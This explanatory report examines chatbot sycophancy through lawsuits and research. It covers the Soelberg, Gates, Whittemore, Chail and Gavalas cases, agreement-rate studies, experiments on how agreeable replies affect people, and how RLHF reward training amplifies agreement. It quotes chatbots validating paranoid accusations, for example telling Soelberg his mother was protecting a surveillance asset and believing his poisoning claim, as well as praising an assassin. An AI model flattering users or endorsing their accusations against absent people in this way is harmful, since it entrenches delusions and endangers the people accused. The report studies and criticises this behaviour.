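Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT turned to his mother, Adams, in July, according to his estate's complaint as summarised by Legal Newsline. The two shared a printer that blinked when he walked past, and he concluded that it was detecting his movements. ChatGPT told him to disconnect it, move it to another room and watch how his mother reacted. "If she immediately flips, document the time, words, and intensity," it wrote. "Whether complicit or unaware, she's protecting something she believes she must not question."

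Adams did get angry when he switched the printer off. ChatGPT called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset".

Most people would be annoyed if someone in the house kept disabling their printer, so Adams was likely to react in a way that would count as evidence against her. She also could not have cleared herself by saying that she knew nothing about any surveillance, because ChatGPT had already said she might be "unaware". Its two explanations left out the obvious possibility that she wanted to print something. The advice also gave Soelberg a reason to watch his mother in her own home and keep notes on her temper.

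It is unclear whether ChatGPT told Soelberg to disconnect the printer before or after he and his mother quarrelled about it. In Legal Newsline's summary, Soelberg switched the printer off because it blinked, his mother got upset, and ChatGPT then told him what the printer was for. The Wall Street Journal also reports ChatGPT's instruction to disconnect it. If that instruction came first, ChatGPT helped to start the quarrel that it later interpreted as evidence against her. If it came afterwards, ChatGPT was suggesting that he provoke another quarrel. A dated log would show the order.

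The Adams complaint contains more of the exchange. ChatGPT allegedly said the printer was being used for "passive motion detection", "surveillance relay" and "perimeter alerting". It allegedly said Adams was either knowingly protecting the device or acting under "internal programming or conditioning". Her estate's lawyers paraphrase the second possibility as "a programmed drone" and write elsewhere, also in their own words, that ChatGPT made her "an enemy combatant". They also claim that ChatGPT "did not once offer a benign or common sense explanation" for the blinking, but they can know this only for the conversations they have seen.

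#### The alleged poisoning

Soelberg also told ChatGPT that his mother and one of her friends had tried to poison him with a psychedelic drug through his car's air vents. "That's a deeply serious event, Erik—and I believe you," the chatbot replied. It added that if his mother and her friend had done it, "that elevates the complexity and betrayal". Legal Newsline places this exchange after the printer incident, while The Wall Street Journal gives no date.

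Soelberg made this accusation himself and named the people he blamed. ChatGPT had already said that it believed him, and it qualified its reply only with the word "if". Adams's lawyers go further and allege in their complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, that ChatGPT "reframed the allegation as part of a coordinated assassination attempt".

Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT ever told him to seek help. OpenAI said it had encouraged him to contact outside professionals, and The Wall Street Journal found a posted chat in which it suggested emergency services because of the poisoning he alleged. Adams's lawyers claim that it never suggested a mental health professional. Both statements can be true. Calling emergency services is the right advice for someone who has been poisoned, but it assumes the poisoning was real. It might still have helped, since a paramedic could have noticed how ill he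 was. But according to the Adams complaint, ChatGPT also identified police officers and emergency technicians as enemies, which would have made him less likely to call.

#### His mother as the enemy

Adams's lawyers write that by the end, Soelberg's mother had become "an enemy that posed an existential threat to his life". Lawyers for his estate write that ChatGPT convinced him she was trying to kill him. Hagens Berman, which represents the estate, makes the strongest claim in *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, where its attorneys argue that the chatbot "encouraged and convinced a man to murder his mother".

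Nothing he posted shows that. Collins and colleagues report that the publicly available chats contain no specific conversations about killing his mother or himself. In the posted messages that reporters quote, ChatGPT's harshest statements about her are that she was behaving like someone protecting a surveillance asset and that, if she had poisoned him, it was a betrayal. These replies are dangerous to send to a paranoid man who lives with her, but neither they nor any other public messages explain a decision to kill her.

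According to the Adams complaint, OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history, citing confidentiality. Her lawyers treat the refusal as concealment. The missing conversations could contain encouragement to kill, repeated advice to see a doctor, or nothing about Adams at all. Those from the last weeks matter most. The Wall Street Journal reports that Soelberg announced he had fully penetrated "The Matrix" about three weeks before the deaths, and Greenwich Free Press mentions that he posted ChatGPT text about himself in the final days. His estate's lawyers were still seeking the transcripts from those days when they sued.

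The claim about Soelberg's suicide has the same gap. According to Courthouse News' summary of the Adams complaint, he killed himself at the chatbot's behest, hoping to join it in the afterlife. In the posted chats, Soelberg brought up an afterlife together, and ChatGPT answered, "With you to the last breath and beyond." That is a terrible reply to a man with a history of suicide attempts, but it isn't an instruction to kill himself.

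According to the complaint from Adams's estate, ChatGPT also identified other people as Soelberg's enemies, including a woman he had been on one date with, an Uber Eats driver and an AT&T employee. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT agreed that his friends were trying to kill him. The press accounts describe no attack on any of these people that summer. Adams lived with Soelberg, and their relationship was also bad for reasons outside the chats. She had told friends that she wanted him to move out. A week before her death, when a college friend asked how things were with her son, she said, "Not good at all."

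In its statement on the Adams suit, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and did not address the merits of the allegations. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's suit continue alongside the Adams suit. The Adams suit also appears in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order on a petition to coordinate the state's ChatGPT lawsuits. Both decisions are procedural and do not establish what effect ChatGPT had on Soelberg.

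### Gates v. OpenAI

In November 2026 James Gates, of Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI and Altman. He alleges that his wife tried to poison him in 2025, and that ChatGPT reinforced her fears of him and helped her plan it. No court has found that she did this. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in October 2025 and dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* describes Gates as a man "who survived being poisoned", but the poisoning is one of his allegations. His wife has not given her side publicly, and her lawyer did not immediately respond to a reporter, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*.

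According to the complaint, Gates suggested in early 2025 that she use ChatGPT to prepare templates for her work reports. She used GPT-4o, and over the summer and autumn she had hundreds of conversations with it about her job, the children's activities and eventually her marriage. She came to treat it as her closest confidant. The couple had been discussing divorce, and she allegedly feared that her husband was spying on her and that he planned to leave her and the children with nothing.

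Gates's lawyers call ChatGPT an "echo chamber and amplifier" for these fears, which they describe as delusions. They say it affirmed her "worst unfounded fears" and "invented new reasons for her to fear her husband". The second accusation is more serious because it would mean some of the fears began with the chatbot.

The messages quoted in the press support the first accusation better. Attack of the Fanboy's *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him* reports that one message referred to her husband's "narcissistic, manipulative personality". The site is a weak source, but it attributes the phrase to the lawsuit. If the quotation is accurate, ChatGPT pathologised a man it knew only through his wife's complaints. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports that the chatbot also praised her as "sharp" and "brilliant". None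 of these messages gives her a new reason to be afraid. The lawyers may have better examples, but for now the claim that ChatGPT invented fears rests mostly on their summary.

Her questions about poison are harder to interpret. According to the complaint, she told ChatGPT that her husband might try to poison her and that she was asking in order to protect herself. ChatGPT allegedly replied that she was "thinking exactly the way you need to in order to protect yourself". If she really was afraid of him, this reply reinforced a belief about another person. If she was feigning fear to get information, she was misusing the chatbot, and there may have been no belief to reinforce. She may also have been afraid and never harmed him. The chatbot had no way to find out why she was asking, because someone afraid of being poisoned could type the same question as someone planning to poison.

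Gates says he has read her chat logs, and his complaint includes screenshots. He may have the fullest record of the three, since Doe has seen very little of what her ex-boyfriend typed and the Adams estate has only the conversations that Soelberg chose to post. But Gates and his lawyers selected the excerpts, and he has an obvious interest in how she appears. Unlike most of the cases so far, this one is told by the third party, without the user's side. When his lawyers call her fears "unfounded", that is his own judgment of accusations against him.

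The husband says he was violently ill for about 72 hours in July 2025 and grew suspicious about two months later, when he found a handwritten note. "She didn't act alone," he said in a statement through his lawyers, but prosecutors decided they couldn't prove that she had acted at all. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to law enforcement. We can't tell from either step whether ChatGPT made her more afraid of her husband.

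Tom's Guide calls this the tenth homicide that ChatGPT "has been accused of abetting", although Gates is alive. The other nine come from a Wikipedia list, so the number is a count of accusations and is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Samuel Whittemore

In February 2025 Samuel Whittemore, 34, killed his wife, Margaux Whittemore, 32, at his parents' home in Readfield, Maine. He also attacked his mother, who survived with broken bones. The Kennebec Journal dates the attack to 19 February and Bangor Daily News (2025) to 18 February. That October a judge found him not criminally responsible and ordered the state to hold him in a psychiatric hospital. Margaux's relatives, some of whom had travelled from France, asked the judge to send him to prison instead.

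Melissa Jankowski, a forensic psychologist with the state, testified at the hearing that he had bipolar 1 disorder with psychotic features and was in a manic episode when he attacked. Nobody had diagnosed him with a mental disorder before. April O'Grady, a psychiatrist for the defence, testified that he believed robots were taking over the earth and that his wife had become part machine.

Jankowski also testified that Whittemore had told her he used ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day before the attack and talked to it like a companion. He said it told him that he was smart, special and doing OK. In her view, stress at work and his focus on AI seemed to have contributed to his mental instability.

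This is better evidence than a complaint because a state expert gave it in court after speaking to him. But she was passing on what he remembered from a period of psychosis, and the court reports quote no chat log. The judge had to decide whether he could understand that what he was doing was wrong, but not what ChatGPT had done.

The reports also contain nothing that ChatGPT said about Margaux. The replies her husband remembered were about him, like most of the ones Dadig repeated on his podcast. A chatbot that tells a manic man he is doing fine may keep him from getting help, and so endanger his wife even if it never mentions her. But nobody has shown that ChatGPT gave him the belief that she was part machine, or agreed with it. Talking to a machine for fourteen hours a day could have suggested the theme, but it could also have been a symptom of his mania.

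### Jaswant Singh Chail and Jonathan Gavalas

On Christmas Day 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Chail, then 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion he had created on Replika, an app whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. Prosecutors read some of the messages in court. When he told the chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

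Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge at the Old Bailey in London sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, when British troops shot hundreds of Indians. That grievance did not come from Replika. Replika's best-known replies encourage him and approve of his plan but contain no new accusation against the Queen.

*Gavalas v. Google* is about a suicide, and most of it falls outside this subject. Jonathan Gavalas had formed an intense attachment to Google's Gemini, and the final exchanges quoted by Court Watch are about the two of them. But the complaint also alleges that Gemini told Gavalas his father was a foreign intelligence asset. His father later cut through a barricaded door and found his body. In its motion to dismiss, Google said that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis line several times, and that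 when Gemini tried to end one conversation for his safety, he told it that it had misunderstood him. The judge had not ruled on the motion when Court Watch published its article.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | Belief about whom | What the chatbot is documented to have said | Prior illness | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soelberg | His mother, and many others | In chats he posted: that it believed his poisoning claim, and that his mother's anger fitted someone "protecting a surveillance asset" | Suicide attempts and alcoholism in police reports; no diagnosis reported | No criminal trial, since he is dead; two civil suits |
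| Gates | The user's husband | In messages chosen for his complaint: that she was thinking the right way to protect herself, and reportedly that he was narcissistic and manipulative | None reported | Charges against his wife dropped; civil suit filed in November 2026 |
| Whittemore | His wife | Nothing about her; by his own account, that he was smart, special and doing OK | Bipolar 1 disorder, undiagnosed until after the killing | Court found him not criminally responsible |
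| Chail | Queen Elizabeth II | In messages read out in court: that it was impressed to hear he was an assassin | Psychotic at the time, according to the judge | Guilty plea; nine-year sentence |
| Gavalas | His father, according to the complaint | Nothing about his father outside the complaint | Unclear | Civil suit; motion to dismiss undecided at last report |

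## How often do chatbots take the user's side, and does it change how people behave?

Journalists and lawyers found most of the stalking and killing cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often chatbots side with their users. Researchers' estimates range from fewer than one conversation in ten to more than nine in ten, depending on what they count as taking sides. Much less evidence exists about the effect on people, and for quarrels it comes mainly from three experiments by one team.

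### Advice from 11 models

In a study published in its final form in Science in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o (the model named in most of the lawsuits) and seven that anyone can download. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so today's chatbots may behave differently.

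The team used three sets of text. The first held 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or a professional columnist. The second held 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole in which the forum had blamed the writer. The third held 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as lying about when one had sent documents or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto one's own work. For each set, the team calculated an "action endorsement rate", which is the share of approving replies among those that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned.

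On the advice requests, the human answers approved 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was higher by 48, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts and approved of 47 per cent of the harmful statements. The widely quoted claim that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than humans do seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the increase is in percentage points, and the models approved in roughly 87 per cent of the advice cases. A relative increase would put that figure at about 58 per cent.

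The rate also leaves out most replies. The median model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The other replies were neutral or approved only by implication, and human checkers couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they included these replies and counted them in different ways. Still, most people who asked these models for advice would have got a practical answer with no explicit verdict.

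The Reddit posts are the most relevant to accusations against absent people, but the human figure for comparison is zero only because the team selected posts where the forum had condemned the writer. The models also had to choose one of two labels, so they couldn't say that both people had behaved badly. On average they cleared 51 per cent of the writers, about as many as a coin toss would have. That average doesn't show whether a model flatters its users, judges badly, or is more lenient than Reddit.

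In July 2026 Science published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts the main findings but questions the method, including the use of human baselines such as highly rated online comments (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026). In a response with the same title, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use one chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and they expect a different amount of agreement in each role. For example, a woman might ask for help wording a message to her ex without asking whether she should send it.

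### The same quarrel from both sides

*ELEPHANT*, by largely the same team and with the same 11 models, includes a test that depends less on Reddit's standards. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the writer and had GPT-4o retell each one from the point of view of the other person, who was supposedly at fault. Each model then judged the two versions separately. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of the pairs, siding with whoever was asking.

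In one pair, a mother and daughter argue while trying to discuss birth control, and the mother tells her daughter that she is young and stupid and knows nothing. The daughter later refuses to help her mother. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o cleared them both. If both had consulted GPT-4o, each could have shown the other a verdict in her own favour.

Clearing both sides isn't always inconsistent, however. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters print a pair of posts about a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, she was having a "much-needed night" with colleagues. A sensible person could think that neither of them did anything terrible. The forum's users can vote that nobody is at fault, but the test doesn't allow that answer. They also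 voted only on the original posts, so it is an assumption that they would have condemned the narrator of the rewritten version. GPT-4o may have made that narrator more sympathetic than the facts allow, but a real mother might do the same, and the chatbot would have no way of noticing.

Klem and Peters also provide the newest figures. Between 30 April and 18 May 2026, they tested four models on 1,000 of these pairs and on 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed. They accessed the models through both the consumer websites and the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. The table shows their results, rounded.

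| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, consumer website | Accepted the writer's framing, consumer website | Validated the writer, consumer website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 60% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | 59% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | 63% | 90% |

The two columns for clearing both sides matter because 96 per cent of the 113 sycophancy studies in a review cited by Klem and Peters used APIs. ChatGPT cleared both sides more than twice as often on the website as through the API, so a researcher who tested only the API would have badly underestimated how often this happened to ordinary users. DeepSeek cleared both sides more often through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that the usual pattern of higher rates on websites may come from extra instructions that companies write there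 to make a chatbot warm and supportive, but their study design can't identify the cause.

Three of the four API figures are much lower than the 48 per cent from 2025. This does not necessarily mean that chatbots have improved, because the earlier average includes several small downloadable models, and Klem and Peters used a different sample of pairs. The newer figures are also becoming out of date, since OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default on 5 May, while Klem and Peters were still collecting data. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short student project from January 2026, reports that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, sided with both narrators less often. That result may be due to the model's reasoning or to something else about it.

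#### Accepting the premise

*ELEPHANT* also tests whether models challenge accusations and other unproven assumptions. It uses 3,777 statements from an advice forum that contain such an assumption, for example that the writer's partner doesn't care about him. The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86 per cent of cases. One writer says, "I feel like I have a psycho girlfriend lol." Alibaba's Qwen replied that she might be behaving in concerning ways. GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviours instead of labels and asked what had been happening.

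People often fail to challenge the user's framing too. On the general advice requests, human answers accepted it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the models. The gap is larger for emotional validation, which appeared in 22 per cent of human answers and 72 per cent of the models' answers. A friend who hears about the girlfriend will probably accept the man's premise too, but is less likely to begin by telling him that his feelings are valid.

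The 2026 figures for framing and validation are less reliable than those for clearing both sides. GPT-4o scored the replies, and Klem and Peters had two people check a sample. Where the two people agreed, they found that the chatbot had accepted the writer's framing in 30 per cent of replies, while GPT-4o's figure for the same replies was 52 per cent. *ELEPHANT* reported good agreement between GPT-4o and its own annotators, so the scoring may work less well on newer models, or with annotators who haven't trained together. ChatGPT's 93 per cent for framing is probably too high, but nobody knows by how much. The both-sides test avoids this problem because the models themselves answer with a label.

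Rankings also depend on the test. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic of a group of models on SycEval, which mainly tests agreement with factual claims, but the least sycophantic of the same models on *ELEPHANT*. A chatbot that gives in when a user insists on a wrong date may still tell him that he treated his wife badly.

### Real conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses real conversations rather than Reddit posts, which are not how most people write to a chatbot. The company sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In 37,657 of these, or about 6 per cent, people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when the user challenged it, praised ideas in proportion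 to their merit and spoke frankly.

By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in only 9 per cent of guidance conversations. But Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), reports rates of 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. Both subjects came up in Soelberg's chats and in those of the woman with bipolar disorder.

Users also push back against Claude more often when discussing relationships. According to Kerns, in *Selling Sycophancy*, they do so in 21 per cent of these conversations, compared with 15 per cent generally. Anthropic thinks this contributes to the higher rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. In a statement that appears in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, the company says that pushback and hearing only one side of the story make it harder for Claude to remain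 neutral.

The 25 per cent figure is probably the most useful one for everyday relationship advice, because it comes from what people actually typed. However, it is a company's measurement of its own product. The classifier can check whether Claude challenged the user but, like the chatbot, it can't tell whether the user deserved to be challenged.

Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of relationship conversations, while in the same spring Claude Sonnet 4.6 validated 93 per cent of Reddit writers whom the forum had blamed. The two figures measure different things. In the Reddit test, a single sentence of sympathy can count as validation even if the reply then tells the writer that he was wrong, whereas Anthropic's classifier flagged failures to be frank. The Reddit test also includes only people whom the forum had blamed, while many of Claude's users presumably had a reasonable complaint.

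Anthropic says that its later model Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The company measured this with a stress test, giving each model real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic and grading what it wrote next. The test is hard, and it is relevant because in most of the serious cases the chatbot had been agreeing with the user for weeks. But the result doesn't show that the 25 per cent rate has halved in ordinary use.

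#### Rare and severe cases

In an earlier study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could undermine a user's grasp of reality or ability to decide for themselves. About one in 300 of the 1.5 million showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The study also estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 (about one in 1,300) with a severe potential for "reality distortion", which roughly means that they could leave the user with false beliefs about the world.

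The 100 million is an illustrative assumption, and "potential" means the classifier flagged a risk in the text. Cases in which the harm appeared to have happened were rarer. The study also found that the risk varies widely by subject. Software development makes up about 40 per cent of Claude's use and carries almost none of the risk, so an average over all conversations understates the risk in personal ones. The published rates don't separate false beliefs about another person from false beliefs about physics or the stock market.

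The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that the affected users at first rated these conversations positively. A company that relied on user ratings to find its worst conversations would therefore tend to miss them.

### Simulated users with delusions

Researchers can't ethically give a sycophantic chatbot to people with paranoid delusions, so they simulate the patients. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a test in which a scripted user's delusion develops over 12 steps. It measures whether the model supports the delusion, whether it helps with something harmful and whether it suggests getting help. All the models tested tended to perpetuate the delusions and enable harm, and they intervened inadequately.

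The researchers conclude that the models have "psychogenic potential", meaning that they could cause psychosis. The test can't show this, because it measures only the models' replies to simulated users, who can't develop psychosis. The set of scenarios is modest, and the researchers admit that it may be hard to draw conclusions about particular themes, which would include persecution by a relative. They also expect conversations longer than 12 steps to be worse. Psychosis-bench did not test this, but it is plausible, and *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) cites logs in which chatbots' endorsement of delusions was associated with longer conversations.

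In a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Klem and Peters summarise, a language model played the user in 20-turn conversations across 14 scenarios. The team scored nine behaviours at each turn, including delusion reinforcement and harmful advice. They scored the intensity of overt praise up to 3, and GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in ChatGPT while GPT-5 averaged 0.78. OpenAI's newer model was much less gushing than GPT-4o, the model in most of the lawsuits. But praise is only part of the problem, since ChatGPT wasn't praising anyone when it told Soelberg that his mother was behaving like someone protecting a surveillance asset.

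### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran experiments to test whether agreeable replies change what people think and intend to do. They recruited 2,405 people in the United States, with an average age of 38, and randomly assigned them to receive agreeable or disagreeable replies. Random assignment is a big advantage over the cases, in which the heaviest chatbot users may already have been the most troubled.

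In the first two experiments, participants read one of four scenarios adapted from the forum Am I the Asshole and imagined themselves as the writer. The scenarios dealt with relatives, shared housing, parenting and social expectations. In all four, the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Participants then saw either GPT-4o's approving reply or a version that sided with the forum. They wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they had been on a seven-point scale. They also rated how much they ought to apologise, act to improve things and change something about themselves. These last three ratings together measured their willingness to repair the relationship.

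In the third, more realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The team had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite. The agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did.

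| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, with the agreeable reply | Willingness to repair, with the agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller when people discussed a real conflict of their own. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on the seven-point scale for being right, and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. Smaller effects are unsurprising here, since people know far more about their own quarrels than about one they read about in a Reddit paragraph, and have usually made up their minds already. Half a point is still a noticeable shift after eight exchanges.

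The messages to the other person are slightly better evidence than the ratings because participants had to write something, although nobody sent them. Three quarters of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approving ones.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that participants became less willing to make up with the other person partly because the agreeable replies mentioned that person less, which kept participants' attention on themselves. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary mentions of the other person separately from approval. Agreeable replies can also mention the other person constantly, as the reports about Doe did, and do that person far more harm.

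#### Which chatbot changed people's minds?

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so we don't know how participants would have responded without talking to a chatbot. We also can't tell from the results whether the agreeable chatbot made them more self-righteous or the disagreeable one made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say they considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

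This matters most in the third experiment, where no forum had judged the conflicts, so some participants had presumably behaved well. The disagreeable chatbot was instructed to treat their behavior as morally unacceptable regardless. If it persuaded someone to make an apology she didn't owe, that would still count as a good outcome in the study. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance can change how people see their own quarrels, but it is weaker evidence that agreement makes people worse than they would have been without a chatbot.

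Rathje and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in another subject. Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme, so the effect isn't limited to the four kinds of conflict that Cheng and colleagues chose.

#### Trust

Participants rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to come back to it with similar questions. Their trust in its competence and honesty was also 6 to 9 per cent higher.

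Neither a warm tone nor the label changed how right people felt. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was larger among people who thought the adviser was objective. According to the team's 2025 preprint, many participants described the chatbot as fair or honest, and did so about equally often whether or not it had agreed with them. Soelberg and the woman in the car were also looking for a neutral judge.

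#### From a missing apology to stalking

These experiments differ greatly from the stalking cases. For the live chats, the team chose fairly low-stakes conflicts, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, to spare participants distress. The participants were ordinary adults, not selected for delusions or fixations. They spent 12 to 20 minutes on the survey, while Whittemore reportedly spent up to 14 hours a day with ChatGPT. The researchers recorded what participants said they intended to do, but did not check whether they apologised or measure threats, surveillance or violence.

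Cheng and colleagues argue that almost anyone can be susceptible, since the effects held across age, gender and personality. But these effects were small shifts in opinion, which don't show that enough flattery could turn almost anyone into a stalker. The experiments also can't show whether a fixated person would react more strongly than the average participant, or hardly at all because his mind was already made up.

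Willingness to repair is also an awkward measure for these cases. Wanting to get in touch and put things right is good after flatmates quarrel over the dishes, but a rejected stalker may want the same thing. If a chatbot persuades him that he was wrong and owes his ex-girlfriend an apology, he would score well on the scale, and she would get another message from a man she has asked to leave her alone.

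## Why do chatbots agree with the accounts they are given?

A man writes to a chatbot that his ex-girlfriend is manipulating him, and the chatbot agrees. Its training may have rewarded agreement, which a company can change. But the chatbot would still have little to go on except his message, which presents the manipulation as fact, because the company can't supply the ex-girlfriend's side of the story.

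### How training on ratings works

A language model that has only learned to continue internet text makes a poor adviser. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns one into ChatGPT. It first trains the model on example answers from people or existing models, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores derive from people's ratings, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard version has three steps:

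1. People compare pairs of answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. One answer to the man might call his ex-girlfriend's silence manipulative, while the other asks what happened before she stopped writing.
2. People can't rate every answer that comes up in training, so the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which can score any answer. The more often people prefer one answer to another, the wider the gap between the two scores.
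3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits the change.

Nobody has to tell the model to agree with users. If raters slightly prefer agreement, the scores will reflect that, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how strong. Their analysis assumes ideal training, which follows this rule:

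new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. Suppose the model can give the man only two replies. Before training, it endorses his accusation 30 per cent of the time and asks for the other person's side 70 per cent of the time. The reward model scores the endorsement slightly higher, and β is 5.

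| Reply | Old probability | Reward | exp(5 × reward) | Old probability × exp(5 × reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the accusation | 30% | 1.3 | 665 | 200 | 54% |
| Asks for the other side | 70% | 1.1 | 245 | 171 | 46% |

Dividing 200 and 171 by their sum gives the new probabilities. Training has changed endorsement from the less likely reply to the more likely one.

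Only the gap of 0.2 between the rewards affects the result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a common formula for turning preferences into scores, this gap means that raters chose the endorsing reply about 55 per cent of the time. That slight preference was enough to reverse the model's usual answer. With β at 10, endorsement would rise to 76 per cent. If the two rewards were swapped, training at the original strength would cut endorsement to about 14 per cent.

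The effect also depends on how likely the endorsing reply was before training. A reply that began at 1 per cent would rise to less than 3 per cent. Shapira and colleagues note that training hardly changes a model that is already confident of its answer regardless of what the user believes. A model can be that confident about a fact such as the capital of France, but not about the ex-girlfriend's motives.

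### What raters prefer

Early evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's rating data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 per cent. The bias towards agreement was small, but about the size of the one in the example above.

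They also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. A persuasive sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The comparison was rather unfair, since the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from thousands of attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time, and human raters also became less reliable as the questions got harder. Those raters couldn't look anything up, and someone who rates advice about a breakup can't look up the ex-girlfriend's reasons either.

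Training on such scores doesn't always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms increased and others decreased as they optimised harder for the scores. Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation. They gave models factual questions along with a user's wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the correcting ones. When they then had a model write several replies and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

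So on most of these questions, optimisation made the model more truthful. But each question had a right answer that a reward model might recognise. "Is she manipulating me?" has no known right answer, and the experiment doesn't show how often a reward model would score a comforting reply above one that admits this.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is stronger when users rate the answers to their own messages. They haven't tested this, but it seems likely for quarrels, where the user is one of the two parties.

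### The April 2025 update

OpenAI added this kind of rating to GPT-4o's training in an update that it began releasing on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

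OpenAI published two accounts of the update within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. According to the second, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons.

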